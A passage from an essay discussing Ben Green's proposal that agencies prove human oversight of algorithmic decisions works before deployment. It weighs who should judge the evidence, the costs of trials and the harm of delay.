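The report must also include evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then laboratory tests with the officials who will use the system, and a plan for monitoring them afterwards. The agency then publishes the report and may not use the system until a democratic body or public process has approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and responds to them.

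A milder version of the idea appears in current American policy debates. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) complains that too many state leaders start by asking how to use AI, and urges them to ask first whether to use it.

### Who would judge the evidence, and at what cost?

Green's reading of the research is more pessimistic than later results support. On average, people do better with AI than without it, and some reviewers do notice when it is wrong. This variation among reviewers strengthens the case for testing, because an agency can't tell from the general literature whether its own caseworkers would notice errors.

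A city councillor can decide whether residents should live with facial recognition, but judging the tests is harder, because the councillor may not notice if an agency planted only easy errors in its experiment. Public comments are likely to come mostly from vendors and organised campaigners. The agency also writes its own report, probably with help from the company that wants the contract. It would be better for an independent auditor or statistics office to check the evidence and for elected representatives to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. Canada's outside expert reviews are a partial precedent for this.

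The cost depends mainly on the size of the agency. The trial described earlier needs about 13,400 claims and 3,350 hours of expert checking. At $40 an hour, that is $134,000, or about 56 cents for each of the 240,000 claims the agency receives in a year. If the developer changes the model every three months and each version needs a new trial, the agency pays $536,000 a year. A small housing office with 500 applications a year could not run such a trial, since it would need almost 27 years to collect the cases. Small offices would have to share one trial of the same system, then each run a cheaper test with planted errors to check that their own staff have enough time and information.

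Waiting can also do harm. Suppose caseworkers get 8 per cent of claims wrong without the model and would get 4 per cent wrong with it. Each month of delay then means 800 extra wrong decisions. Green's default favours the existing human process, which never had to pass a test. The agency could reduce this problem by running a limited pilot, randomly assigning some claims to the new process and checking the results before extending it. The pilot would also produce better evidence than a laboratory study, where officials know that no claimant will lose their rent money.

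Even an imperfect version of the procedure would change who has to answer for the cleaner's refusal. The agency's director would have signed a public report stating how many errors caseworkers catch and how long they get for each file. If managers later cut that time from 15 minutes to two, investigators could compare the agency's practice with the report and would have no reason to begin with the caseworker.
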